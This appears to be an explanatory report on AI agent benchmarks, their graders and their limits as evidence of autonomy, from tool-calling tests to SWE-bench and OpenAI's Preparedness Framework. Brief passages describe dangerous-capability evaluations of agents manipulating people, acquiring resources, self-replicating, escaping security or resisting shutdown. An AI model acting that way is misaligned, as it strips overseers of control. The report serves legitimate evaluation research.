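# AI agent benchmarks and what they can say about autonomy

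## What an agent benchmark is, and what autonomy means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, choosing each action based on what it has observed so far. Its central component is a model, nearly always a large language model, that reads and writes text. The tools turn some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in a controlled environment, with a rule for scoring what the agent did. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release new models, and many readers take a high score to mean that the agent works on its own. Whether it does is a question about autonomy, a word that researchers use in two different ways.

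The term "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes a language model that decides for itself how to do a task and which tools to use. An agent that asks permission before every step fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, their account of a workshop of more than forty experts, also report no consensus on a definition. They would rather treat agency as a matter of degree than argue over which systems qualify.

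The loop matters most for benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates it with an expense claim. A user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans the steps (read each photo, extract the amount and vendor, pick a category, submit the claim through the company's system) and starts. Then the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it might pause to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, Claude updates the plan with what it learns and continues.

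### The parts of a benchmark

The model does the reasoning, but it can't file a receipt without a harness, also called a scaffold. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits, passes its requests to the tools, and returns the results. A harness for the expense claim might include a rule that Claude never submits anything without the user's confirmation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the "evaluation harness", which hands out the tasks, records the runs and adds up the results. Here, "harness" alone means the agent's harness. The article also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, so a score listed with only a model's name is incomplete.

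The environment is whatever the agent can observe and change during the test, such as a copy of a shopping site, a desktop computer, or a folder of code. Benchmark builders usually seal it off from the outside world so that every run starts from the same state and mistakes harm nobody. Agents can access the environment in different ways even when the tasks are the same. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the agent worked on a benchmark of command-line tasks by sending keystrokes to a terminal and reading the screen, where an unchanged display did not mean that a command had finished. The benchmark also lets other agents run commands directly.

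A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a criterion for success. It comes with a budget, which may limit time, money or tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). A tight budget can make a capable agent look weak. In its example protocol, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, therefore recommended spending at least twice as much on computation as the same task would cost in human labour. In the more recent evaluations behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also check after the runs whether the model had enough tokens.

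The last part is the grader, which is the test, program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Language models handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and someone has to check them against human judgement. Human experts are the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive. Any grader has to check the right evidence. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database, as Anthropic's engineers note.

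METR found that success on a task can vary a lot across repeated runs, even when the agent and prompt are identical, so careful evaluators run each task several times and average the results.

### One task from instruction to score

Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands to a computer. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks in fields from system administration to scientific computing. Each task comes with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system that software can create and discard), a set of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible.

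Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial* builds a deliberately easy task to show how a task's parts work together. The instruction is to create an SSH key pair, two matching files, one private and one public, that let a person log in to a remote computer without typing a password. It specifies both files' names and location, and that they should have no password protection. The container runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with the key-making program already installed. The reference solution is a single command. Before any AI model is given the task, a dummy agent runs that command, and the tests confirm that it works.

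The real agent runs next. The person running the test chooses a harness and a model separately; the tutorial uses Terminus (Terminal-Bench's own harness) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model reads the instruction and writes a command, the harness types it into the container, and the model receives the output. A competent agent would need one command to make the keys and perhaps another to check that they are there. Terminal-Bench tasks also have a time limit, so a slow agent can run out of time.

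The tests enter the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read them. One test checks that both files exist. The other checks that only the owner can read or change the private key and that anyone can read the public key. If both tests pass, the agent has solved the task. In a benchmark of 89 tasks, each solved task adds about 1.1 percentage points to the score.

Neither test checks for a password, so an agent could ignore that half of the instruction and still pass. So could an agent that created two empty files with the right permissions. The developers note in the code that a real task would have more tests. Tests can also check for something the instruction doesn't mention. Anthropic's engineers describe an audit of Terminal-Bench that found a task that asks for a script without saying where to put it, while its tests look in one particular place. An agent can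 write a working script and still fail. The engineers therefore advise that the instruction should make clear everything the grader will check, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any attempt.

### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can achieve under given conditions, and benchmarks usually report it as the share of tasks completed. Agency is the range of files, accounts, websites and other systems the agent can act on with its tools. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent acts without human involvement in a particular deployment. Human involvement means anything a person does during the work, including planning, answering a question, approving an action, interrupting or taking over.

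*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses an example to distinguish agency from autonomy. An agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised and with only a calculator as a tool, would have little agency but a great deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback would have more agency and less autonomy.

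Feng and colleagues define autonomy by design, as the extent to which the developer built the agent to operate without its user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of agents in everyday use, instead treats autonomy as a property of the deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's way of supervising and the product's design. The two can differ in practice, since a developer may build a product to ask for approval and a user may then turn those requests off. This report uses the deployment sense. It also counts only people as users, whereas Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so here consulting a second agent does not count as involving the user.

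Readers of policy documents will meet a different distinction, between autonomy and agency. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, surveys existing definitions. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press article on the paper by PPC Land, the OECD reserves "agency" for the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt a strategy. By that definition, a thermostat has autonomy but not agency. Agency in this sense requires much more than having many tools.

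The rival usage of "autonomy" causes more trouble because it makes autonomy a kind of capability. METR's protocol concerns systems that can accomplish substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. An agent that hires or manipulates people to help it still qualifies. In one of METR's scenarios, somebody steals a model and uses it for a harmful project. A product's approval settings don't matter there, since a thief would presumably not keep them. METR needs to know how hard a task the model could complete if nobody helped.

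METR's protocol scores agents in units of human working time. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person, with level n covering 4^n to 4^(n+1) minutes. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, level 3 tasks take roughly one to four hours, and level 6 tasks take several weeks of work. The evaluator averages the agent's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get a total, L, and converts that to a horizon in hours with the formula H = 4^L / 60. One of METR's illustrative agents succeeds on every task at level 0, then on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and on none after that. Its total is about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

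That number describes the difficulty of the work. METR's guide to these evaluations says the tasks are meant to isolate core abilities, such as reasoning and recovering from errors, and to avoid results that depend heavily on a model's "disposition". A habit of stopping to check with somebody would probably fall under disposition. METR also says that its current measure, the time horizon, is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously.

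Both usages are reasonable, and METR's is common. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. But using one word for both meanings would be confusing. In this report, "autonomy" has its deployment sense, and "capacity for autonomous work" means the hardest work an agent can complete reliably without help, even where researchers call that autonomy.

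A programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. Anthropic notes that the user has to approve each action by default. On Monday the programmer keeps that setting and reads every proposed edit and command before approving it. On Tuesday the programmer turns on automatic approval and goes to a meeting. The agent's autonomy is low on Monday and high on Tuesday, even though the model, the tools, and their combined benchmark score are the same on both days.

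Several scales name these differences, including a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues. On the OECD's four-step scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, Monday's arrangement is "human-in-the-loop" and Tuesday's is "human-out-of-the-loop". If the programmer had stayed at the desk on Tuesday, ready to interrupt, the arrangement would have been "human-on-the-loop". At the lowest step, the system only makes recommendations.

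### The decisions that fall to an agent or a person

Besides approving actions, a person can keep other decisions or hand them to the agent. The expense claim involves five kinds of decision that come up in most agent work.

- Choosing the goal. The traveller wanted the money back and said so. Claude set itself smaller goals along the way, but it did not pick the job.
- Planning. Claude broke the claim into steps. The traveller could have dictated them, and there are arrangements in between: in Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits and approves it before anything happens.
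- Settling ambiguities. Claude could look up the hotel cap. Whether the traveller would rather pay the excess or ask for an exception is something no policy document contains. Anthropic draws this same line, between gaps that an agent can fill by research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. An agent that stops at every question gives up most of what makes it useful, and one that never stops will sometimes misread what the user wanted.
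- Approving risky steps. Claude's users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude reads a calendar freely but asks before it sends an invitation. Somebody also has to decide which steps count as risky, and usually the user or the developer does that in advance.
- Deciding when to stop. The agent may judge that it has finished, or that it needs help. A person may interrupt it, or the budget may run out. In the terminal experiments of *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, the agent ended a run by calling a "finish" command, which the researchers did not treat as evidence that it had solved the task.

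In the SSH task, the person who wrote the instruction chose the goal and settled most of the ambiguities, down to the file names. The agent planned the work and decided whatever the instruction left open, such as the length of the key. Nobody approved the agent's actions, because the worst it could do was damage a disposable container. The agent also decided when it was done, within the time limit.

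## The first agent benchmarks: tool calling, AgentBench, WebArena and GAIA

The best-known early benchmarks for language-model agents date from 2023 and 2024. Before then, researchers mainly tested language models by asking them questions. MMLU, a standard test of this kind, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, according to *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). But a model can answer exam questions without taking any actions. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that most existing tests could not show whether a model could act as an agent.

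Some older tests involved actions, but only in a limited way. Text adventure games often restricted the player to a fixed set of moves. Other researchers recorded people using websites, then checked whether a model predicted each person's next click. Xie, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *OSWorld* (2024) that this method assumes a single right way to do a task and penalises every other way. It is fairer to let the agent work and then check the result, which a program can often do. Programmers already graded AI-written code this way, by running it against tests.

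The software and services needed for such tests also already existed. Researchers could build private copies of familiar websites using free software for running shops, forums and code-sharing sites. They could reset those copies between runs using containers and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one). Thousands of online services offered APIs, or application programming interfaces, through which one program can send requests to another. A researcher could therefore run hundreds of tasks with nobody present, which kept the tests cheap and repeatable but removed the user whom a deployed agent might consult.

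### Scoring a tool call

The smallest piece of agent behaviour a benchmark can score is a single tool call, in which the model names a tool and fills in the inputs it needs, called arguments. For *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), engineers built 73 working tools, such as a weather forecast, and computer science students wrote 314 dialogues containing 753 correct calls. The survey *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (2025) counts API-Bank among the first benchmarks to test systematically whether a model can plan and choose calls in context.

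To take an invented example, suppose a user asks for a table for four at a restaurant called Rosso, at 7 p.m. on 9 March 2023. The student who wrote the dialogue has recorded the correct call:

`BookTable(restaurant='Rosso', date='2023-03-09', time='19:00', people='4')`

Before the test, the system resets its databases so that every model starts from the same entries. The grader looks in the model's reply for a call in the required format, and the system runs it. To pass, the call must make the same query or change to the database as the recorded call and return the same result. A model that left out the number of people would fail, as would one that called a non-existent tool named `ReserveTable`. A model that booked a table for two would also fail, even though the booking would go through.

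The test also counts a reply with no tool call as an error. In a real product, such a reply could be right, for instance if the user forgot to give a time and the agent asked for one. But the students had to write requests that the available tools could resolve, so clarifying questions should rarely be needed.

GPT-4 made 60.2% of the calls correctly, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3, an older model. GPT-4 scored 63.7% when it was given the tools' descriptions and 37.0% when it had to search for the right tool first. It scored highest, at 70.0%, when it had to both search for tools and plan a chain of calls, although that part of the test had only 50 dialogues. The main results include no human score.

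Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that function calling had lacked a standard test because it was hard to judge whether a call was valid and to collect a varied set of real functions. Their leaderboard pairs more than 2,000 questions with functions and answers, according to LLM Stats' *BFCL* page. Its grader breaks each call into its parts, arranged in a syntax tree, and compares them with the reference answer. The grader can therefore check a call without running it, and differences in spacing or in the order of named arguments don't affect the result.

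The Berkeley leaderboard has since moved towards longer tasks. Version 3 added tasks that take several turns, and version 4 added agent tasks involving web search and memory. The agent tasks now make up 40% of the overall score, and multi-turn tasks another 30%. A further 10% comes from questions where the model should make no call because none of the available functions fits. LLM Reference's *BFCL* tracker listed 77.5 as the best score among 56 model variants on 26 October 2026, but did not record which harness was used.

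For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 APIs from an online marketplace and had ChatGPT write requests that needed them. They did not set one correct series of calls for each request, because the services change over time and a request can have endless solutions. Instead, ChatGPT graded each attempt as a pass or fail, and its grades matched those of human judges 87.1% of the time. The researchers gave most of the models the relevant APIs for each request, so those models did not have to find their own tools.

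GPT-4 passed 57.2% of the requests with a common method that alternates reasoning and action, and 71.1% with a method that let it abandon a failing approach, go back and try another. ChatGPT, the weaker model, passed 64.8% with the second method, more than GPT-4 did with the first, so the method mattered more than the model in that comparison.

ToolLLM's scores may still rank agents that one team tested together, but they are a poor way to compare results from different years. By the time of *StableToolBench* (2024), only 44.4% of the APIs still worked, and one agent with a published pass rate of 57.0% on a group of the requests reached only 34.0% when the test was repeated. Under a later version of the grading rules, an agent that fails a request still passes if the grader decides that the available APIs could not have solved it. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found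 that pass rates under those rules depend heavily on which version of GPT does the grading.

### Websites and computers in a sandbox

AgentBench tests whole tasks, in eight environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Test problems | GPT-4's score | Average of 27 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions and changes files with typed commands | 144 | 42.4 | 10.8 |
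| Database | Looks up and changes records | 300 | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a large store of linked facts | 150 | 58.8 | 13.9 |
| Card game | Plays against a simple program | 20 | 74.5 | 12.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a story by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 | 16.6 | 3.5 |
| Household | Does chores in a house described in text | 50 | 78.0 | 13.0 |
| Web shopping | Finds a suitable product in a simulated shop | 200 | 61.1 | 30.7 |
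| Web browsing | Chooses actions on web pages | 177 | 29.0 | 11.6 |

The environments are scored in different ways. In the household environment, 78.0 means GPT-4 completed 78% of the tasks, while in web browsing the score is based on correct steps. A plain average would also give more weight to environments where every model does well. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a model's score in each environment by the models' average score there, then take the mean of the eight results. GPT-4 gets 78.0 / 13.0 = 6.0 for the household environment and 61.1 / 30.7 = 2.0 for shopping, and its overall score is 4.01.

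That overall score means GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model of 2023. It doesn't show how much of the work GPT-4 could do, and the main results have no human score to compare it with. Some failures also had little to do with the tasks. Across all models, 53.3% of database runs ended because the model broke the required format and the harness didn't let it try again. Researchers still use AgentBench, for example in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026).

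*WebArena* covers fewer kinds of work in more realistic detail. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picked four prominent kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a website's content. They built a working copy of each, filled it with data from real sites, and added tools such as a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. They used copies because live sites change and some block automated visitors, which would have made comparisons unfair.

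WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. Some require the agent to find information, such as the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders. The grader compares the agent's answer with a reference, using GPT-4 when the right answer could be phrased in many ways. Other tasks require the agent to change something, such as by posting a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. For that task, a program checks that the newest post is in the New York forum and contains the words "a car in NYC", so a garbled post there would pass if it included those words.

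The best agent in 2023, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the students' failures and found that half came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the task unfinished. Some tasks may well be faulty, but the students' score is weak evidence that many are impossible. *WebATLAS* (2025) nevertheless treats it as such evidence, and uses a quality-checked set of 165 tasks instead. College students tested by Xie and colleagues got 88% of 100 WebArena tasks right. A human baseline evidently depends a good deal on who takes the test and which tasks they get.

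OSWorld extends the sandbox from websites to a whole desktop computer. Its 369 main tasks run on Ubuntu and use real programs for email, spreadsheets, image editing and other work. Of these tasks, 101 need more than one program. The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. Many tasks begin partway through the work, with files already open, because that is often when people want help.

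Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different functions to check the results, since one task may require a correct spreadsheet and another may require that the browser no longer holds any of Amazon's cookies. They spent about 1,800 hours building the benchmark. The best agent, GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen, scored 12.24%, and no model that relied on screenshots alone reached 6%. Students who had not used the software before scored 72.36%, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. Like WebArena's first scores, these agent scores are out of date, because the models tested are at least two years old.

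### Short answers from the open web

Mialon and colleagues built GAIA to test agents on the real web instead of in a sandbox. Its 466 questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. They fall into three levels, based on how many steps and tools the question writers needed to answer them. Each question has one short answer, which keeps grading simple: a program checks whether the agent's answer matches the reference, allowing for small differences in format.

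One of the easiest questions concerns a clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. It asks for the trial's actual enrolment as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The question's writer recorded eight steps:

1. Search for "nih" on Google.
2. Open the NIH website from the top result.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
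4. Open the "More" menu and select clinical trials.
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the trial ran from January to May 2018.
7. Switch to the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrolment and write down the number.

The answer is 90, and the question's writer took eight minutes to find it. An agent can use any other method, because GAIA grades only the answer. A lucky guess would get full marks, though Mialon and colleagues chose answers that are hard to guess and told the question writers to avoid any that appear in plain text online.

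The wording deliberately specifies which website to trust, which trial the user means and which enrolment figure to report, so that the question has one right answer. Two more people independently answered each question to check this, and only 68% of the questions passed as first written. The researchers corrected or dropped the rest. They acknowledge that the added details make some questions sound unnatural, and that a real user would ask an underspecified question. A useful assistant would then have to pick the most trustworthy source or cite the ones it used. The researchers left this out because it is difficult to grade.

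People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins, ChatGPT's add-on tools at the time. GPT-4 needed human help to reach that score, because users had to select plugins by hand and the researchers chose the ones that seemed best for each question. The researchers also tested AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 select its own tools. It scored 14.4% on the easiest level and 0.4% on the middle one, while GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored 30.3% and 9.7%. AutoGPT's settings may explain part of the gap. Still, a ranking by score would place the agent that needed a person's help above the one that worked alone, without showing that they differed in autonomy.

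### The decisions left to the agent

These tests divide decisions between the task's author and the agent much as the SSH task did. The author sets the goal and tries to remove any ambiguity, and the agent plans how to reach the goal and decides when to stop. Nobody approves its actions. Because GAIA has no sandbox, it avoids tasks that involve uploading files, posting comments or booking meetings on real sites. WebArena and OSWorld give the agent no action for asking a person questions, so when it is unsure it has to guess or give up.

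WebArena includes some deliberately impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct response is to say so. When Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-4 agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. When they removed that instruction, its success rate on possible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

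The overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41% because most of the tasks are possible, but the higher-scoring agent was worse at recognizing when it couldn't do a task. Both agents used the same model and differed only in their instructions. A company might reasonably prefer the more cautious version, especially where a wrong action has serious consequences.

OSWorld also includes 30 impossible tasks and gives an agent credit for declaring failure on them. An agent that immediately declared failure on every task would therefore score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024. Low scores on such a benchmark are hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would score by declaring failure on every task.

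### A safety test without a user

ARC Evals (later METR), a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested agents for danger rather than usefulness, examining whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new circumstances. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the project built four agents and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from simple text retrieval to fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further). In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues reported that the agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. They warned that these tests could not rule out more capable agents in the near future.

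Leaving out the user made more sense in ARC Evals' test than in WebArena. A shopping agent normally has a customer who can answer questions, so a test without one omits part of the job. The agents that worried ARC Evals, like the stolen model in METR's later scenario, would have nobody to ask, so the test's results bear directly on the capacity for autonomous work. But with only 12 tasks, the results are more useful as a list of what the agents could and couldn't do than as a percentage.

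### Cost, overfitting and reproducibility

By 2024 there were enough agent benchmarks for researchers to start criticising how people used them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues objected in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that most published results ignored cost. A developer can often raise an agent's score by letting it call the model many more times, which costs more. In their experiments on a test of short programming problems, simple methods such as retrying could match much more elaborate agents for far less money.

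They also worried about overfitting, where developers tune an agent to a benchmark's tasks so that it does well there and worse elsewhere. One leading WebArena agent contained hand-written rules for specific kinds of task on its websites. Benchmark builders can guard against this by withholding some tasks, or just their answers, as Mialon and colleagues did for 300 GAIA questions. They can also vary the tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises OSWorld because every task has a fixed starting state, goal and checking script. It also notes that no automated process verifies that the tasks are feasible, although OSWorld's builders had two people try each one by hand.

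Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues also found that differences in set-up and errors in evaluation code made published scores hard to reproduce. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that the run-to-run variation METR found has an extra source on GAIA, where agents search the live web.

Kapoor also led the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a response to these criticisms. According to Lassiter and Bent, it has three parts. A shared evaluation harness runs agents on nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench for software repair and τ-bench for customer service. A public leaderboard reports cost as well as accuracy. Automated analysis of the agents' logs checks for shortcuts that a final score would not show.

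For GAIA, the team tested 14 models in two agent harnesses, using 165 questions with public answers. These are some of the results:

| Agent harness | Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude Opus 4, high | 64.8% | $666 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% | $122 |
| Open Deep Research | GPT-5, medium | 62.8% | $360 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | o4-mini, low | 58.2% | $73 |
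| Open Deep Research | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | $110 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $74 |
| Open Deep Research | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | $415 |

The top two agents differ by 0.6 percentage points, which is one question out of 165, but the first cost more than five times as much to run. A ranking by accuracy alone would have put the more expensive agent first and left out the difference in price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two results are 27 points apart, and the worse one cost over three times as much. That gap can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the reasoning setting also changed. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both harnesses.

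The best of these scores is far above the 15% of 2023 but still well below the human 92%, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figures come from a larger set of questions. All the models in the table date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest available. The costs cover running the agents but not a person's time spent supervising or answering questions, which could easily be the larger expense in a deployed product.

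## SWE-bench and its successors: repairing real software

WebArena and GAIA use tasks invented for the benchmark, but tasks for a coding benchmark can be taken from existing software projects. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, people report problems in posts called issues. Somebody then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The history of a popular project therefore contains many real problems, each with an accepted solution and often with tests that check it.

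Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned this history into a benchmark, SWE-bench, in 2023. AI companies soon quoted SWE-bench scores when announcing new models, and OpenAI also used the scores as evidence about how autonomous its models were.

### From an issue to a graded patch

SWE-bench draws on 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The agent receives the issue text and the repository (the project's code) as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch (a set of changes to the files) without seeing the tests that check it.

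The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail before the original fix and pass after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

One sound task comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra in Python. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The issue included the few lines needed to reproduce the crash. An agent can run those lines, trace the error to its source, change the code and run the lines again. The fail-to-pass test gives `kernS` the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1), so any repair that makes the reported example work will pass.

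*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) criticises a different task. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are labels that declare whether a value should be text, a number and so on. The user gave a short example and asked for the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

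The programmer who originally fixed this issue wrote a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention this function. An agent could therefore make pyreverse draw exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because the test file would stop with an import error before checking any diagram.

The tests worked well enough for their original purpose. Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) that programmers mostly write such tests to confirm that one particular fix works, so the tests don't need to accept every other working fix.

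### Screening the tasks for fairness

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

OpenAI reports that 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue, 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution, and many had both problems. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI says was probably too many. From the remaining tasks, the company kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then picked others at random to bring the total to 500. It released this set as SWE-bench Verified.

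GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in its best harness, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Easier tasks could explain some of that rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

Most of the remaining tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two thirds of the original fixes change ten lines or fewer and 86% touch a single file. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that an agent can handle long projects. This is one reason METR developed its time horizon, which measures how long a task an agent can complete.

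The screening also changed what the benchmark could show about autonomy. OpenAI's example of an unfair task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect, described where the code ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The maintainers could have made the setting work or removed it. After discussion on the pull request, they settled on a warning that the setting was unused and would be removed in a later version. The hidden test passes only if the code gives that warning word for word.

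An agent can't see the discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing. A new contributor to the real project would have asked the maintainers what they wanted, but an agent in SWE-bench has nobody to ask. Removing such tasks therefore makes sense if the aim is to measure coding skill. The remaining tasks, however, are mostly those where the issue already specifies what the software should do. A high score on them is good evidence that an agent can carry out well-specified repairs, but hardly any evidence about whether it would ask, make a sensible assumption or carry on regardless when a request has a gap in it. SWE-CoWork, a later benchmark of software work in which the agent must ask colleagues, provides better evidence about that.

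### The score as evidence of "Model Autonomy"

OpenAI had a safety reason for wanting an accurate score. Its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a "Model autonomy" risk category with four levels.

| Risk level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when explicitly told to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, or carry out well-specified coding tasks in a simple repository with a basic harness |
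| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself with minimal instructions, escape from current security, or do AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was rated high or lower. SWE-bench was one of several tests for the medium level.

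In this report's terms, the category concerned the capacity for autonomous work, regardless of whether a user would approve each edit. The policy's definition of medium risk referred to well-specified coding tasks, so a benchmark without ambiguous issues suited it reasonably well. The unfair tests were a serious problem for this purpose, because a model that failed impossible tasks would look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. OpenAI also acknowledged that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the medium level and needed other tests alongside it.

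The category didn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split it into three:

- AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. This became a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures before releases and ties to required safeguards. A model reaches the high threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would.
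- Long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

The last two became "research categories", because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm. It also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in how the policy worked in practice. So the level that SWE-bench had served as evidence for no longer exists, though in February 2026 OpenAI still described tracking software engineering ability as an important part of the policy. That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the policy again.

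The 2025 version separates dangers that had been combined in one score. A model might be able to speed up a research team that checks every result long before it could run an attack that nobody directs. Success at repairing bugs is at best indirect evidence that a model can do either.

### Unfair tests and memorised answers

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

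OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue never described. For example, one SymPy pull request had fixed three separate issues, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

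The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, the flaw rate among the rest is probably much lower.

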